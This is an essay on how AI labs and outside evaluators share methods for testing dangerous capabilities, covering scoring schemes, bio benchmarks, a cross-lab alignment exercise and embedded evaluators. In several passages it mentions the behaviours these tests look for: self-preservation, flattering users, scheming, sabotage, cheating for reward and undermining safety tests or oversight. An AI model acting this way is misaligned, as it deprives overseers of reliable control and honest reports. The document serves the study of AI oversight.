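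For self-proliferation, Google DeepMind's researchers built on ARC Evals' work, which they credited, and added a new way of scoring. Early agents failed almost every long task, so their scores didn't show how close a model was to success. The researchers therefore had an expert help the agent by picking the best of several next steps the model proposed, and they measured this help in bits. Picking one of eight options supplies log₂ 8 = 3 bits. An agent that needs this help four times in a task receives 12 bits, which implies that its chance of choosing the same steps unaided is 1 in 2¹², or 1 in 4,096.

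A team that included Marius Hobbhahn, head of the evaluation group Apollo Research, then checked the method. In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) found that it underestimated the true success rate on every task they tried. The calculation treats the expert's choice as the only one of the eight options that would have worked. If two of the eight would have worked each time in the example above, the agent's chance is (1/4)⁴, or 1 in 256, which is sixteen times the estimate. This error matters in a safety test because it makes a model look less dangerous than it is.

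ARC Evals, Anthropic and Google DeepMind tested for the same ability but scored it differently. ARC's staff described how far each agent got, Anthropic counted the tasks a model could pass at least once in ten tries, and Google DeepMind measured how much help a model needed. In each case, the idea and some of the tasks came from ARC.

Others have also been able to reuse Google DeepMind's work because it published some of the tasks. The Inspect library includes hacking challenges from the 2024 paper and OpenAI's persuasion games, and any developer can run both. Tests probably now spread more easily through public libraries like this one than through contact between laboratories.

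### Evaluators who work for several companies

The companies have also used the same outside testers. The *GPT-4o system card* reports that METR and Apollo Research both assessed the model, with METR running a simple agent built on it through a set of long tasks. In July 2025 OpenAI named five outside testers in its answers to a questionnaire, published in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025): the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs. It had given outside testers early versions of its o3 model as well as the release candidates. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* records that Apollo assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage in July 2026.

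Outside testing gives the public some comparable results. For GPT-5, it included METR's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person would need) at which a model fails half the time. METR applies the same measure to different companies' models, so readers can compare the results, which they can't do with the various versions of Make-me-say.

A company can have its models tested for years without adopting the tester's methods. OpenAI describes its outside assessments as open-ended work in which teams "apply their own methods", and says that they supplement the tests it runs under the Preparedness Framework. The outside group gives the company a result but keeps its procedure. Companies also share limited information with each other. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal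 models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each participant, and each participant approved what METR could disclose from its non-public information, so a company could learn from the public version only what its rivals had agreed to release.

The laboratories' use of the same evaluators fits the common-source explanation, and ARC Evals' influence in 2023 is the best example. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both adopted ARC's kind of test in their own work. There is less evidence that either adopted the methods of Apollo or the government institutes, though both could have done so without announcing it.

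### One risk, and the questions all three companies ask

The strongest evidence that test methods moved between laboratories comes from biology, the area of risk that all three companies take most seriously. In 2025 the companies' reports on their models (OpenAI's for o3 and o4-mini, Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4 and Google's for Gemini 2.5) all included questions from LAB-Bench, a set of laboratory problems by the research organisation FutureHouse. All three also used questions on solving practical problems in virology from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit.

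Developers did not all use FutureHouse's test of laboratory protocols in the same way. OpenAI rewrote 108 of its multiple-choice questions to require a short written answer, so guessing was much less likely to earn marks. If each question had four options, a model that knew 47% of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 60% on the multiple-choice version and 47% on OpenAI's. With a pass mark of 55%, it would pass the multiple-choice version and fail OpenAI's.

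Each company then added its own tests. Anthropic ran a trial in which people drew up plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and reported that those who had help from Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those who had no help from Claude. OpenAI wrote questions about practical know-how that is hard to find in print, and Google had experts ask its model open-ended questions. Each company decided for itself what the combined results meant for its threshold.

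FutureHouse and SecureBio are outsiders, as ARC was, and neither had an author on the 2023 paper. Their questions spread because they were good and available, and because writing virology problems whose answers a model can't find in a textbook is slow and expensive, so a company gains little by repeating the work.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to run their own alignment evaluations on each other's public models. Both published their results on 27 August. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI* (Crouse, 2025), OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and the models Anthropic tested included GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Anthropic also tested o3 and o4-mini, two of OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

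Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, describe Anthropic's half of the exercise. They tested whether the models flattered users, reported wrongdoing on their own initiative, tried to preserve themselves or helped people do harm. They also tested whether the models had the skills to undermine safety tests and human oversight. The tests used simulated settings, and the companies switched off some of the models' usual safeguards.

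Anthropic found o3 and o4-mini to be as well aligned as its own models or better, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*. It was more concerned about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially over misuse. VentureBeat similarly reported that, in both companies' results, reasoning models resisted attempts to bypass their rules better than general chat models did. Anthropic had a motive to find fault with a competitor, so its favourable verdict on o3 is more credible than the same verdict from OpenAI would have been.

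OpenAI (2025) called the exercise the first of its kind, but it was a modest transfer of method. Each company ran its own tests and reported its results, and neither committed to adopting the other's tests. Anthropic hoped the exercise would help establish best practices that companies could use in their everyday work. Staff at each company learned something about how the other tests its models, and they may have used some of that in later work.

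The exercise also avoided most of the dangers the 2023 paper had warned about, because it mostly tested alignment and covered only models already available to the public. A company following the paper's advice would choose this design, but lawyers for two competing companies would also recommend it.

The Frontier Model Forum offers a more permanent channel. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and in March 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying new abilities. This resembles the paper's proposal that developers warn one another when a model passes certain thresholds. A company can give such a warning without sharing the test it used, and the Forum's members have published no common suite of tests for dangerous capabilities.

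### Embedded evaluators

Outside testers have usually had little chance to see how a company tests its own models. Apollo Research complained in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that until recently outsiders often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. By then, the model may already have done harm inside the company. Apollo's example was the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development.

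In September 2026 Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. If both companies fully kept these promises, the same few groups would see the internal tests of rival companies, which has never happened on this scale.

Anthropic moved first, naming the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. This was an awkward choice because the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody with other significant business with a laboratory should do this work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic said on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun to give a team from METR employee-like access and was also working with SecureBio. METR's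 six staff received company computers, office space and access to internal tools, and could publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

METR's first results under this arrangement came out on 5 November. It reviewed Anthropic's own account of the risks from automated AI research and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models had been low. But METR, which had access to the company's evidence, did not interpret it entirely as Anthropic did. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

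METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows more about what can pass between laboratories. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions, say that Anthropic had made redactions and describe the important ones, but a rival would have little information with which to repeat the assessment.

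Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had removed nothing from *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), although older, stronger terms let it veto publication altogether. The reviewers had seen only Anthropic's internal risk report. With deeper access, an evaluator can learn more but the company has more to withhold, so such access may improve the quality of the public's conclusions without spreading the methods behind them.

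OpenAI's arrangements were slower and narrower. In October it dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed that the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). On 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced agreements with four groups:

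- Apollo Research has six people at the company for four months, studying whether models try to subvert their developers and whether anyone would notice.
- METR is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, and to test the company's monitoring.
- Transluce, a research group, is to spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations.
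- Goodfire is to study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the most relevant task here, an examination of how well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and attempts to earn a reward by cheating. Transluce, an outside body, will judge OpenAI's methods as well as its model, and intends to share its insights with the public. If it later examined another company's tests, it could compare the two companies' methods.

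Apollo's pilot does seem to include a transfer of method. In its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* of 30 September 2026, Apollo Research proposed that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. Under the agreement that OpenAI announced 47 days later, Apollo tests four such claims, the first being that training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers. The procedure came from the evaluator, as ARC's had in 2023, although Apollo was presumably already negotiating with OpenAI when it wrote the principles.

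The terms limit what else can be shared. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme but argued that it did not meet Altman's pledge of employee-level access. According to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, made the same complaint. She pointed out that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages and that only two groups seemed to be allowed to talk to staff. OpenAI replied that this kind of work had no standards yet and that it expected the relationships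 to deepen.

METR now works with both companies, so it is the most likely way for test methods to pass between them. Its staff can't share confidential information, but they will know which tests proved useless at one company, and that is bound to influence what they ask for at the other.

### How much secrecy could hide

The companies have good reasons to keep some methods private, including the risks of misuse and of training to the test that Shevlane and colleagues had described. Anthropic cites both malicious actors and commercial sensitivity as reasons for withholding safety information. The commercial reason deserves more suspicion because a company could use it to avoid embarrassment, but describing how a laboratory speeds up its own research would plainly help its competitors.

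The lack of public evidence does little to show that the laboratories haven't exchanged tasks. If Google DeepMind had given OpenAI a set of questions about making pathogens, neither would have announced it. This applies most to elicitation, where the useful knowledge consists of prompts, fine-tuning recipes and small tricks that staff can pass on in conversation or take to a new job.

Secrecy is a poor explanation for the differences in scoring, however. A rule such as "one success in ten tries counts as a pass" is no use to a terrorist and reveals nothing about a product. Anthropic published that rule in September 2023, along with its pass mark of half the tasks, and any company could then have copied both for free. OpenAI's framework of December 2023 and Google DeepMind's of May 2024 included neither. If they had copied the rule, outsiders could have compared the three companies' models.

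The companies may have thought the rule a bad one, and Anthropic itself reduced the threshold to a checkpoint a year later. A common scoring rule would also have been of limited use while the companies' thresholds measured different things. OpenAI and Google DeepMind could get the same score on the same hacking test and still have to respond differently.
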